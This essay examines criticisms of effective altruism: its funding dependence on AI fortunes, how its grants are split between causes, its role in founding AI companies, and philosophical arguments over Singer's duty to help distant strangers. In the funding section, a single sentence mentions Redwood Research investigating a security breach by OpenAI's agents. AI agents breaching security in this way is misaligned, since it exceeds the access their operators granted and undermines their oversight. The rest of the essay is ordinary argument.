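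The centre's record also partly supports Techdirt's charge that the movement attracts people with global poverty and then leads them to AI. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on its main introductory website covered several longtermist causes but left out global poverty, then the most popular cause among members. The centre's 2018 handbook gave far more space to AI than to any other subject. The centre accepts that it presented the views of some of its staff as those of the whole movement, and it has since changed both the reading list and the handbook.

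This error is connected to the movement's ideas. An employee who believes that AI safety does a hundred times as much good as bednets will be tempted to think that an even-handed reading list will lead to more deaths. A movement that ranks causes therefore needs a firm rule that it describe itself accurately, because its most convinced members will have the strongest reasons to make the description misleading.

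The centre's list is limited as evidence because the centre chose the items itself, mostly included mistakes that affected outsiders rather than its own staff, and last updated the page in early 2024. Still, few critics could have discovered how EA Funds had changed its standard if the centre hadn't told them.

### A few very rich donors

FTX's collapse was so damaging partly because a few donors provided much of the movement's money, as they still do. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grantmaker, directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so one couple supplied roughly four-fifths of the money.

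Effective altruism depends on rich patrons, as many museums and universities do, but it has the additional problem that its newer donors mostly get their wealth from the same industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that a further $40 billion a year depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic, one of the AI companies whose wealth the movement hopes to receive, listed its shares on 19 November. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

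In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and another major funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If a charity had five donors who each had an independent 10% chance of ruin, the chance of losing them all would be 1 in 100,000, but it would be close to 10% if all five had put their money into the same AI companies. One respondent thought this might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would do less good if AI progress had stalled.

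Donors can also influence what people are willing to conclude. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Its researchers may be independent, but if such groups come to rely on AI fortunes, they will have a financial interest in the success of the companies they are supposed to scrutinize. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, suggests that billionaires' economic interests have captured the whole movement intellectually. That is difficult to test, and many effective altruists want AI companies to slow down, which would cost those donors money. Financial dependence gives outsiders a good reason to check the community's conclusions about AI, but it does not undermine the core principle.

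### Whether the money stays inside

Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that the movement increasingly funds its own members. As evidence, he counts about $840 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development.

Coefficient Giving's own totals roughly support the 58%. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in approved grants for people and farm animals. If the total was about $1 billion, that leaves about $600 million, or 60%, for its other work, which is mainly on catastrophic risks. The $150 million is harder to check because the $400 million also includes grants for farm animals and for campaigns for more housing in American states.

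Public databases are unreliable for such totals. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* estimates the 2025 totals from incomplete records, and a commenter thought Coefficient Giving's database might lack up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. Money Coefficient Giving gives through GiveWell can also appear twice, or under only one of the two organizations.

Davis's figures also leave out most of what GiveWell does. GiveWell directed about $427 million in 2025 to programmes for the global poor. If none of this overlaps with Davis's count, global health received 46% of the combined total and long-term risk 39%. If all of the $150 million passed through GiveWell, the shares are 38% and 44%. Either way, the two causes received similar amounts across the two organisations. Davis is right about the largest grantmaker and the direction it is moving in. Its spending on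 technical AI safety more than tripled in a year, from $46 million to $157 million.

These figures show which causes received money, but Davis's accusation is about which people received it. The social scientist Lyman Stone similarly complained that the movement's grants for AI, pandemics and research largely subsidize white-collar wages. Scott Alexander quotes him in *Contra Stone On EA* and asks whether Stone would object to paying a cancer researcher who found a cure. The reply is partly fair, since research always involves paying researchers. But a cure for cancer would be easy to recognize, while nobody can yet show how much most AI safety research has reduced the danger. When results are this hard to measure, grantmakers can more easily favour their friends without noticing.

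They do work in a small community. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, mentions in a footnote to his letter that in December his wife became a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to MATS in 2019. Berger was right to disclose the connection, but it doesn't prove favouritism. To prove that, Davis would need cases where grantmakers turned down better proposals from outsiders.

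Torres gives a clearer example of effective altruists spending money on themselves. Effective Ventures bought a large historic house in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million to use for conferences and other events. Torres calls the house a castle and the purchase secret, though The New Yorker had written about it in August 2022, months before Torres publicized it. At Singer's figure of about $4,100 per life, $18.5 million could have saved about 4,500 people. The real cost is lower because the owner can resell the house, but effective altruists ask other people to compare their spending with the lives it could save, so they should expect people to judge this purchase the same way.

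### Building what it feared

Effective altruists have warned about advanced AI for years while helping the companies that build it. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was an early example. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic when it started in 2021, and Bankman-Fried put in about $500 million the following year. Torres considers Anthropic "basically an EA organization", although Dario and Daniela Amodei reject the label. Scharpf finds it paradoxical that the company's listing documents include more than 90 pages of warnings that its technology could be catastrophic. She accuses Silicon Valley of using effective altruism to excuse such risks.

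An early argument for earning to give, which Torres attacks in MacAskill's work, held that an altruist who takes a harmful job at a bank adds little harm, because someone else would have taken the job and done the same damage. If she also gives away $50,000 a year, she saves about 12 lives annually at $4,100 each. 80,000 Hours has since advised people against seriously harmful jobs in almost all cases. But many people in the movement reasoned similarly that someone was going to build AI, so it was better for careful people to be among the builders.

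The comparison with the bank fails at an important point, because the altruist who takes the job replaces another banker, while a new AI company adds a competitor and so can speed up the race. Its founders have to show that their influence on how people build and use AI outweighs this. Scharpf herself reports one piece of evidence in their favour. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands to drop its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while OpenAI quickly signed on. This suggests that it matters who runs such a company, but it doesn't show how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

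Davis adds that safety research itself has sped up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was meant to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful to paying customers. Many effective altruists make the same criticism. He also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests for choosing a cause, because nobody has a sound technical plan for it and because a company worth $1.5 trillion is not neglected.

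The second of these points confuses AI with AI safety, since investors can spend heavily on AI while very little goes to making it safe. On the first, Berger writes that better AI models have made practical safety experiments easier, and that the main shortages are now of money and skilled people. He runs an organisation that funds the work, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he has also changed his mind. For years he worked on health and doubted that AI risks were as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought.

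If helping to build AI companies was a mistake, it may turn out to be the movement's most serious one. The decision came from a habit effective altruists teach, of asking what would happen if they stayed out. That is a good question, but people can easily answer it in their own favour, especially when the answer lets them do fascinating and well-paid work. The doubt is about an applied conclusion, and someone who thinks effective altruists answered wrongly can use the core principle to argue that they should have stayed out.

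### The lives saved and who gets the credit

The strongest evidence in the movement's favour is GiveWell's estimate that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 lives (GiveWell 2021, revised November 2025). The money pays for 101.2 million bednets, malaria medicine for 76.1 million children, vitamin A for 142.2 million children, and vaccinations for a million infants who would otherwise have missed them.

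GiveWell hasn't gone back to calculate what each grant made before 2020 achieved. It assumes that a dollar in those years did as much good as the average dollar in 2021, and it thinks this probably understates the total because the best opportunities were cheaper in the early years. Singer's figure of 340,000 is also out of date. In October 2026 GiveWell (2019) raised its estimate to over 430,000 deaths averted by money it had directed through 2025. This total includes recent grants that went outside the top charities and were mainly meant to prevent deaths.

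Effective altruists can't take credit for all of this. GiveWell started before the movement had a name, and more than 160,000 people have given through it or on its advice, many times the number of active effective altruists. Most may simply have wanted a good charity. The post on Crooked Timber accepts, for the sake of argument, that GiveWell does more good than harm, but doubts that a movement committed to longtermism and earning to give does. Yet Coefficient Giving, which has much closer ties to the movement, estimates that its own health grants have saved over 100,000 lives. GiveWell's total probably includes many of these lives, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

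Scharpf would give the credit to economists. Years before effective altruism existed, Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered the use of randomized trials to find out which anti-poverty programmes work, work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2019. Scharpf accuses the movement's early charity evaluators of repackaging the economists' findings for tech donors. Stone likewise credits Innovations for Poverty Action, which runs such trials.

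Alexander agrees that this research group does excellent work but points out that it doesn't recommend charities. Without GiveWell, he writes, the average donor wouldn't have known where to give. He compares Stone to someone who thinks farms have made grocery stores unnecessary. In 2007, the guides available to ordinary donors mostly graded charities by how little they spent on overheads, which is a poor measure of what they achieve. Scharpf is right to insist that GiveWell's founders didn't invent the trials, but they led donors to give a great deal of money based on the results.

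### Whether the movement has raised giving

Stone also argues that effective altruism has had little or no effect on how much people give. He used Google search data to find that interest in it is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and Boston, then looked at tax data on charitable giving. People in both places gave only a little more than average, and their lead had, if anything, shrunk since 2010.

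Alexander replies that Stone's method couldn't have detected an effect. He estimates that there are about 10,000 active effective altruists worldwide. If a quarter of them live in the Bay Area, they make up 2,500 of its 10 million people, or one in 4,000. If they give 10% of their income and everyone else gives 3%, Alexander calculates that they raise the area's average from 3% to 3.0025%. That increase is too small to see on Stone's graph, which is marked in steps of half a percentage point.

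Alexander makes a small mistake in his calculation. Effective altruists give seven percentage points more than their neighbours, so they raise the average by 7/4,000 of a point, to 3.00175%. He thinks it would take 500,000 of them in the Bay Area to raise the average by half a point, but the correct figure is about 714,000, which strengthens his objection. National data would be no better, because Americans give nearly $600 billion a year and everything GiveWell directed in 2025 comes to less than 0.1% of that.

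So Stone is right that the movement hasn't visibly changed how much Americans give, and Alexander agrees that it hasn't succeeded as a mass movement. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims the movement has transformed charity, but it doesn't show that joining makes no difference to what a person gives.

Alexander cites a survey of his own readers. The 773 effective altruists among them gave an average of 6% of their income, and the 3,118 others gave 1.5%. People reported their own giving and may have exaggerated it, and readers of his blog are an unusual group. The comparison also can't separate the movement's influence from generous people being more likely to join. Even so, 6% is well short of the 10% in his calculation.

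In *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, Whitfield (2025) estimates that each dollar the organisation spent on its operations caused $6 of giving to highly effective charities. He tried to count only donations that people wouldn't have made otherwise. The organisation published this evaluation of itself and had to guess what its members would have given without a pledge. If the true figure were half his estimate, each dollar would still have caused $3 of giving.

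## Whether the duty to help strangers holds everywhere

Peter Singer argues that giving is a duty, although Giving What We Can persuaded more people to pledge when it called giving an opportunity. If Singer is right, people who could easily give and don't are doing something wrong, wherever they live and whatever their neighbours do.

### Singer's argument

Singer wrote his 1972 essay about East Bengal, now Bangladesh, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into destitute refugees. A *Study Guide* to the essay, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, divides his argument into four premises. In its moderate form, the argument is roughly this:

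1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. We can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to aid organisations.
3. We can give without sacrificing anything morally significant, for example by buying fewer new clothes.
4. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

It follows that we ought to give the money and that keeping it is wrong. Singer rejects the usual view that such gifts are charity, which people deserve praise for giving but no blame for withholding. To show that his view would not have seemed strange in other times, he quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote in the thirteenth century that whatever a man has in excess belongs by natural right to the poor.

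The fourth premise of the strong argument is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Suppose a pianist can save a stranger's life only by reaching into a machine and losing two fingers, which would end her career. Her career is morally significant, so the moderate principle lets her refuse. But losing a career is not as bad as dying, so the strong principle requires her to reach in. Singer believes the strong principle, but he offers the moderate one because even that would make people in rich countries live very differently. How much a person would have to give up under either principle depends partly on what others give.

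Singer counts doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice, so neither principle tells a pension fund's treasurer to steal for a malaria charity.

The fourth premise makes the duty universal. The second and third are claims about the world that could turn out to be false. The philosopher Leif Wenar disputes the second, arguing that aid, unlike wading into a pond, can have harmful side effects. Singer accepted in 1972 that population growth could make famine relief futile, and wrote that people who believed this should support population control instead. Such fears proved exaggerated, and later evidence suggests that parents choose to have fewer children when fewer of their children die. Facts like these change Singer's advice about where to give without changing his principle.

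The fourth premise doesn't mention where victims live or who else could help them. Singer defends this by saying that any principle of "impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever" forbids us to discriminate against people merely because they are far away. The New Atlantis complains that he never says which principle he means. The choice matters because a principle can be universalizable without being impartial. A principle is universalizable if everyone in relevantly similar circumstances could act on it. "Help your own compatriots first" meets this requirement, since Kenyans can follow it as easily as Americans, but it isn't impartial, because it counts compatriots' interests for more. Someone who puts compatriots first can therefore be consistent, so Singer can't refute her by appealing to consistency alone.

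Singer (1997) uses the case of a child drowning in a pond to argue that we have a duty to help strangers wherever they are. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, he describes asking his students whether they would have to save the child if it meant getting their clothes muddy and missing a class. They unanimously say yes. But a student could say yes because she accepts a narrower principle, perhaps that we must rescue people who are nearby. We can test narrower principles by changing one feature of the case at a time and seeing whether the duty disappears.

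### Distance

The philosopher Peter Unger (1996) uses this method in *Living High and Letting Die*, starting with two cases. In the first, a driver meets a trespasser who has cut his leg badly on barbed wire and will lose it unless someone takes him to hospital. The blood would do more than $5,000 of damage to the leather seats of the driver's vintage Mercedes, so he drives away. In the second, a man throws away a letter from UNICEF, correctly believing that a $100 gift would have saved more than thirty children. Most people Unger asked thought the driver did something seriously wrong and the man with the letter did nothing wrong.

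These judgements are hard to defend. The driver would have had to pay fifty times as much to save one leg, and the trespasser was partly to blame for his injury. Unger's price for saving children is far too low, but the puzzle remains at Singer's figure of about $4,100 per life, since $5,000 could still save a child's life instead of a man's leg.

Distance doesn't explain the difference. If the driver hears the trespasser over a radio from ten miles away, people still condemn him for driving off. If the man gets his UNICEF letter at a holiday bungalow in Haiti, with some of the dying children just over the wall, people still excuse him. Unger's evidence is informal, since he asked students, colleagues and friends, and no graduate student would agree to run proper experiments, but readers can easily try the cases on themselves.

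In *More Drowning Children* (2025), Scott Alexander makes the distance much greater. A surgeon is operating on a patient in China through a robot when a medical student there starts to choke. The surgeon can save him with the robot, but will then be late for lunch. In another case, someone in New York is looking at Dublin through a live video link at three in the morning when one of the only two people there starts to choke. The other doesn't know what to do, and the New Yorker could talk her through it. Walking away seems wrong in both cases.

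Frances Kamm, the best-known defender of the view that distance matters, can accept all this. Kamm (2012) explains in *The new problem of distance in morality* that people usually take the question to be whether, all else equal, we have a stronger duty to help strangers who are near just because they are near. The surgeon may have a weaker duty to someone in China than to someone in the room, but even a weak duty outweighs lunch. To find a difference in strength, we need cases where helping requires a greater sacrifice. In cases from Kamm's earlier work, a traveller can save a drowning child by putting $500 into a machine that operates rescue equipment. Kamm thinks the traveller has a stronger duty to pay if the child is in a pond beside her than if the child is in a distant part of the country.

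University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* gives her reason, which is that what is close "looms larger" from a human point of view, and morality allows us to act from that point of view. This explains why people may attend more to what is near them, but it doesn't show that they may ignore everything else. If nearness doubled the strength of the duty, someone who had to spend up to $5,000 on a child nearby would still have to spend up to $2,500 on one overseas.

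Psychologists have found that people think a nearby person has a stronger duty to help than a distant one when being near makes her better able to help, but not when both can warn the victim by text message. So effectiveness may explain much of the intuition that distance matters. Hartford adds that if nearness strengthens a claim to help, the consequences for refugees are disturbing. The nearest countries would have the greatest duty to help them, even when others are much better able to take them in. Refugees would also have a reason to make dangerous journeys, because arriving would strengthen their claim.

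The New Atlantis defends nearness as a source of information. Someone who sees one child drowning in front of her and another, on her phone, drowning in China doesn't need to flip a coin, because she can reach only the first. The article compares the pull of nearby needs to market prices, which carry information that no central planner has. Singer grants that we should help people near us first if we are better placed to judge what they need. But donors can pay staff who live near the people they want to help, so the need for local knowledge is often no reason to favour the donor's own town.

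### Other people who could help

Singer asks whether someone has less of a duty to save the child if other people by the pond have noticed it and are doing nothing. Alexander imagines a caterer at a convention of a thousand sociopaths who have all just said in a poll that they would do nothing to save a drowning child. He writes that they might as well be furniture. In Unger's version, three other drivers hear the trespasser's call for help, all of them richer and closer than the fourth driver, but people still blame the fourth for ignoring the call.

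If one of the sociopaths were already swimming towards the child, Singer's principle would allow the caterer to stay out of the water, because there would no longer be a death for her to prevent. Her duty therefore depends on whether anyone else will help, not on how many people could.

Some people have a special responsibility to help. A father who looks at his phone while his child drowns behaves much worse than a passer-by who does the same, but the child still needs one of them to help. Unger makes the same point about governments. They could prevent most deaths from poverty more easily than private donors can, and they are wrong not to, but someone who knows they won't do it still has a duty to help.

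### Children who keep coming

People's intuitions support Singer less clearly when the need never ends. Alexander imagines a man whose house has burned down and who must live for some months in a cabin downstream from an enormous city. A drowning child floats past about once an hour. He saves one a day and stops worrying about the rest. Five years later, back in his home town, he sees a child drowning in the local river and would have to give up ten times as much to save this one. Alexander thinks most people would excuse him for ignoring the thirty-seventh child at the cabin but not for ignoring the one at home.

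One explanation is a blogger's "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", the idea that people become responsible for a problem by coming into contact with it. But the man is in contact with both children. Alexander suggests that the first rescue also brings a person admiration and good feelings, and that later ones bring less. He thinks both ideas describe how people judge one another but would be terrible rules to live by. Suppose the cabin's owner could spend $525 either on moving it out of earshot of the children or on curing a sick girl he hardly knows. Moving the cabin would end his contact with the problem without saving anyone.

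Repetition does make the duty more demanding. If each rescue takes 20 minutes, saving all 24 children takes eight hours a day, and the moderate principle would let the man stop well before that. He would still have no reason to think the thirty-seventh child mattered less than the first. Even the original pond case can involve continuing need. In a version in The Philosophers' Magazine, the child's mother is alone and starving, so the rescued child will die within hours unless someone also provides food and medical care, perhaps for years. Repeated need therefore limits how much one person has to do, but it doesn't exclude anyone from the duty.

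Alexander's own solution is to ask what people would agree to before birth if none of them knew who they would become, a device he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. He thinks they would all agree to pay a modest amount into a common fund for people in terrible situations. In an emergency, whoever was closest would act for everyone, as the police send the nearest officer. Nearness would then matter in practice, although nobody's life would count for less because they were far away.

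No such fund exists, and Alexander concludes that giving as if it did is virtuous but not obligatory. He still thinks people should save a child drowning nearby, partly because they would expect others to save theirs. He therefore rejects the usual excuses for ignoring distant strangers without accepting Singer's duty to help them. But the child with malaria hasn't broken the agreement, and people who feared being born as that child would surely have asked for a rule about what to do when others don't pay.

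### One child or a statistic

A donor to a bednet charity never meets the child she saves. Nobody can identify the child even afterwards, because most children who sleep under the nets would have lived anyway. To test whether this matters, suppose the fence between a pond and a school with 1,000 pupils has broken. One pupil will drown this year if nobody mends it, but no one can say which. If mending it would only muddy her coat, a passer-by ought to mend it, just as she ought to pull out a child who had already fallen in.

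Some philosophers think the child in the water has a stronger claim, because he faces almost certain death and each pupil faces only a one-in-a-thousand risk. That could justify saving him first if the rescuer couldn't do both. But one of the pupils will lose as much as he would, and not knowing which one doesn't make her death any less bad.

Unger thinks we judge these cases differently mainly because some needs are conspicuous, and a bleeding man at the roadside holds our attention in a way that a letter doesn't. He compares us to a decent Southerner before the American Civil War, who could see at once that punching a stranger was wrong but saw nothing wrong with slavery, because everyone around him practised it. The comparison gives us reason to doubt our feeling that failing to give is innocent, though it doesn't prove that failing to give is seriously wrong.

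He also considers whether a sudden emergency creates a stronger duty than lasting poverty. The trespasser had lived reasonably well until his accident, whereas the children in the UNICEF case had been badly off all their lives, so if anything it would be fairer to help the children.

### Changing every feature at once

Tests that change one feature at a time can't refute a rule that depends on several features together. Someone could hold that we must help whenever at least three of four conditions are met: the victim is near, nobody else could help, the need won't recur, and we know who the victim is. The surgeon's case meets every condition except the first, and the caterer's meets every condition except the second, so this rule requires both to act. A bednet donation meets none of the conditions, so the rule doesn't require it.

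We can answer this with a case that also fails all four. Suppose a retired engineer in Ohio gets a message, sent by mistake to a hundred people, about a faulty valve at a foreign waterworks. The valve will let in enough poison to kill one child a month, and nobody knows which child. Any of the hundred could close it over the internet for a month at a time, but the other ninety-nine won't bother. Closing it would delay her lunch. It still seems plainly wrong for her to delete the message and go to lunch.

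So people can have a duty to help even when none of the four conditions is met, provided that the helper loses little and the help is sure to work. Saving a life with bednets costs thousands of dollars, and the donor has to trust an estimate. These differences are real, but they concern the second and third premises, which are about whether giving works and what the giver loses.

### Family, friends and fellow citizens

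None of these cases makes the rescuer choose between a stranger and someone she loves. If a woman's son is drowning in one pond and a stranger's child in another, nearly everyone thinks she may save her son first, and most think she must. Unger accepts that close relatives may have a very strong claim on us. The New Atlantis explains that this is hard for an impartial view to capture because what a man owes his friend depends on the friendship itself, whereas we can describe what anyone owes a drowning child without knowing who the child is.

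The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known objection of this kind in the 1970s. He discussed a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. Suppose the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits people to save their wives in such situations. Williams said the man has "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

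Derek Parfit's view that people should have whatever motives lead to the best outcomes would let the man act on love alone, but it would still justify his love by its results. Williams gives good reason to doubt that impartial benefit has to justify everything we do. But his example is about an emergency that threatens the wife's life, so we can learn little from it about what the couple should do with their spare money once she is safe.

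Mounk's story about the borrowed toaster is a comic example of a similar mistake, even if someone made it up. The borrower's excuse was "I ran the numbers", but he left out that the toaster was his classmate's and that borrowing it had given him a duty to her in particular.

Singer's principle doesn't justify the borrower's failure to return the toaster, because breaking a promise is wrong in itself and returning it wouldn't have stopped him from helping anyone. He was following a different principle, that people should always spend their time on whatever produces the most good. Mounk keeps the simpler idea that reasonably affluent people have good reason to donate a generous share of their income and to think hard about where it will make a real difference.

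Fellow citizens also have special claims on one another. They live under laws they impose on each other and pay for the same schools and courts, so they owe each other a fair share of what these provide. A government has further reason to put its citizens first, because it acts for them and spends their taxes. This doesn't imply that foreigners are owed nothing. When Unger sets his case of the wounded trespasser in Bolivia and makes the man a Bolivian, almost everyone still thinks an American visitor behaves abominably by driving away.

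Valuing compatriots more than foreigners doesn't settle where someone should give, because she still has to say how much more she values them. Suppose it cost $410,000 to save a life in her own country and $4,100 to save one abroad. If she counted one compatriot as equal to ten foreigners, she would still do ten times as much good by her own standards if she gave abroad. Giving at home would do more good only if she counted one compatriot as more than a hundred foreigners. The home figure is invented, and there may be cheaper ways to save lives there.

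### A universal duty among others

We can have a duty to help strangers everywhere and still have other duties. The philosopher Richard Chappell uses the word "beneficentrism" for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among the central projects of a person's life. He is a utilitarian, but he points out that non-utilitarians can accept beneficentrism too. A beneficentrist can think that stealing is wrong even for a good cause and that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. She only has to deny that other people's welfare may be a minor concern.

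This fits the core principle of effective altruism, which is about a considered share of one's resources. A mother can let her special duties affect how large that share is and then be impartial about where it goes. She doesn't have to rank her daughter against a child in Malawi every time she buys a birthday present. The New Atlantis objects that moderate effective altruists can live like this only by borrowing from other moral views, which their own ideas imply are irrational. That is a fair complaint against those who treat every attachment as a bias, but it doesn't apply to the core principle, which leaves room for other duties.

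In *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* (2026), Alexander argues that nearly everybody cares more about the people close to them, and that the real disagreement is over whether they should care a thousand or a million times more. Critics often suspect that concern for strangers takes something away from the people close to us. Alexander discusses an experiment in which people divided 100 "moral units" among different groups, so anyone who gave units to foreigners had fewer left for compatriots. Anyone who gave units to a cousin also had fewer left for her own child, yet we don't normally think that kindness to a cousin wrongs a child.

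Alexander is right about kindness but less so about money, because a family can't spend the same dollar twice. Still, a gift abroad can replace a luxury rather than a child's school trip. He also thinks people who are kind to one group are usually kind to others, but his evidence is weak, mostly loose comparisons between American liberals and conservatives. Whether or not he is right about this, beneficentrism requires only that most well-off people can meet their special duties and have something left over.

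Chappell's view answers the charge that impartial concern crowds out love, but it doesn't settle how much anyone should give. It is vague about how central the project has to be, so two people could both accept it and give very different amounts.

### Crary's objection to the impartial standpoint

Alice Crary makes a more fundamental objection, that the impartial standpoint itself is a mistake. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* draws on the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. Consequentialists often speak of taking "the point of view of the universe", a phrase that Singer takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Crary denies that anyone can understand what matters from such a detached position. She thinks we need feelings and close attention to particular people to see, for example, that a polite remark is humiliating, so someone who set these aside would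 understand less about the situation.

Crary also rejects the idea that we can first work out which state of affairs is best and then ask what to do about it. In her view, helping others is one part of being a good person, and justice limits it. An employer who owes her workers wages shouldn't ask whether the world would go better if she gave the money to charity. The money isn't hers to give, so Crary would say that talk of the "most good" misdescribes the employer's choice.

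Crary may be right about this, but Singer's argument needs only the judgement that a child's death is much worse than the loss of some new clothes, not a ranking of every possible outcome. A person can make that judgement from an ordinary human point of view. Someone who has sat with a sick child and seen what the illness did to him and his parents has learned this through feeling and close attention. Being impartial then means recognizing that another child's illness is just as bad when she isn't there to see it.

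We can also miss serious wrongs when we attend to particular people. A slaveholder could be tender and perceptive with his own family and fail to notice what he was doing to someone else's. Crary could fairly answer that many abolitionists changed minds by describing the suffering of particular slaves, rather than by calculating. But readers moved by one person's story still had to conclude that it was wrong to enslave people whose stories they had never heard, and that conclusion requires something like impartiality.

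Comparisons are also hard to avoid. A donor with $4,100 can't support every good cause, and if she refuses to compare them, she will probably choose out of habit or because of advertising. Crary gives her reason to distrust any single number meant to measure everything of value, but not to ignore numbers when two charities are doing the same thing, such as preventing malaria deaths, and one prevents twice as many.

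### What remains of the duty on each view

These views disagree about the grounds and limits of our duty to strangers, but most of them leave some version of it in place.

| View | What limits the duty | What a well-off person still owes distant strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's strong principle | Only a loss as important as the harm she could prevent | Very large sacrifices |
| Singer's moderate principle | Any morally significant loss | At least what she would spend on trivial luxuries |
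| Kamm | People nearby can have a stronger claim | Help, but less than she would owe people nearby |
| Alexander's agreement | Most people aren't paying into the fund | Nothing strictly, though giving is virtuous |
| Special duties | Family, friends and compatriots come first | Help with what remains |
| Chappell's beneficentrism | Rights, promises and special duties | A serious, lasting effort |
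| Crary | Justice and the other virtues | What justice and kindness require, with no general duty to do the "most good" |

The duty to help strangers is easier to defend than the further claim that we should help wherever our money does the most good. Someone who gives extra weight to neighbours or compatriots may still owe a lot to people abroad, but she has rejected part of effective altruism's core principle. She can agree with Singer about the pond and still choose a local hospital over a bednet charity, at least when the difference in lives saved isn't too large.

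Some libertarians deny that we ever owe strangers help. The law in most American states comes close to this position, since it generally doesn't require a passer-by to save a drowning child. But few people would want to defend it as a moral view if they were faced with a drowning child.

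## What a principle asks of one person when others ignore it

Many people who would save a drowning child still wonder why they should give much to strangers when their neighbours give nothing. Suppose a woman lives on a street where everyone could easily give but only she does. Some philosophers think her neighbours' refusal makes no difference to what she owes. Others think she owes more, since more people now depend on her.

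### Three ideas about everyone

A principle can apply to everyone whatever people do. A rule against theft applies even in a town full of thieves, and a resident who steals can't excuse herself by saying that others steal too. If people ought to help strangers, a woman ought to help them even if she is the only one on her street who does. This doesn't settle how much help she has to give.

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, thought people should act only on policies that they could also want everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his own wouldn't get him a loan. A policy of never helping anyone also fails. A society could live by it, but Kant thought nobody could rationally want it to, since everyone sometimes needs help. His test therefore supports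 a duty to help but doesn't establish how large that duty is.

The everyday question "what if everyone did that?" is about results. In 1961 the American philosopher Marcus Singer (not Peter Singer) built a theory on it. According to his generalization argument, if everyone's doing something would have bad consequences, nobody should do it without a good reason. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* gives the example of Molly, who supports a candidate called Stephen. Her vote won't affect the result, so she would rather spend the time on something else. Many people would ask her to consider that Stephen could lose if enough of his supporters reasoned the same way.

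The question is misleading when the right act depends on what other people do. In *The Life You Can Save* (2022), Peter Singer estimates that at least a billion people are affluent, meaning they earn more than the average in Portugal. If each of them sent $4,100 to the same malaria charity, it would receive at least $4.1 trillion. It would soon have all the nets it could use, and other charities would get nothing. This is no reason for the woman to withhold her $4,100, because the others won't send theirs.

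Marcus Singer noticed this difficulty. If everyone gave to the charity, most of the money would be wasted, and if nobody did, children would die, so the argument seems to forbid both giving and not giving. He concluded that the argument doesn't apply in such cases. We can also better describe the woman's policy as giving where money is most needed after accounting for what others give. Everyone could follow that policy, since donors would move on to other charities once the malaria charity had enough.

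The same question can make a duty look smaller than it is. In his 1972 essay, Peter Singer considered the argument that if everyone in his position gave £5 to the Bengal relief fund, the refugees would have enough, so he had to give only £5. He answered that this would follow only if the others were actually giving £5.

### Judging acts and judging rules

According to act consequentialism, an act is wrong if the person could have done something else with better results. Act consequentialists consider what will happen if this person acts, rather than what would happen if everyone acted alike, so they treat other people's behaviour as one of the facts of her situation. If a malaria charity has enough money, a donor should give elsewhere, and if few others are giving, her gift will probably do more good.

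Act consequentialists can often explain why Molly should vote, too. Suppose Stephen's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in all, and Molly has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Her vote is then worth $3,000 on average. But if she has no chance of affecting the result, act consequentialists will usually have to accept that it's fine for her to stay at home.

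Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, and choose the rules by their results. The philosopher Brad Hooker has developed the best-known current version, which Driver (2002) sets out in a review of his book *Ideal Code, Real World*. Hooker thinks an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalized it. Hooker therefore asks "what if everyone did that?" about accepting a rule rather than performing an act. This avoids the problem with the malaria charity, because a rule can require people to consider what others are giving.

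Hooker takes "overwhelming majority" to mean about 90%, which Hooker and Fletcher (2008) defend as a compromise in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*. The figure has to be close to 100% because moral rules are for the whole of society, but below it because a code that everyone accepted wouldn't need to cover people who break the rules.

One of Hooker's rules is to do good for others, with some priority for the worse off, until one's sacrifices add up to something significant over a lifetime. He doesn't ask for more because demanding rules are hard to teach to children, who start out caring mostly about themselves and a few others. He gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). Suppose a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it, but teaching it would take away 7 units instead of 1.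 The simple code would then do 1 unit more good overall.

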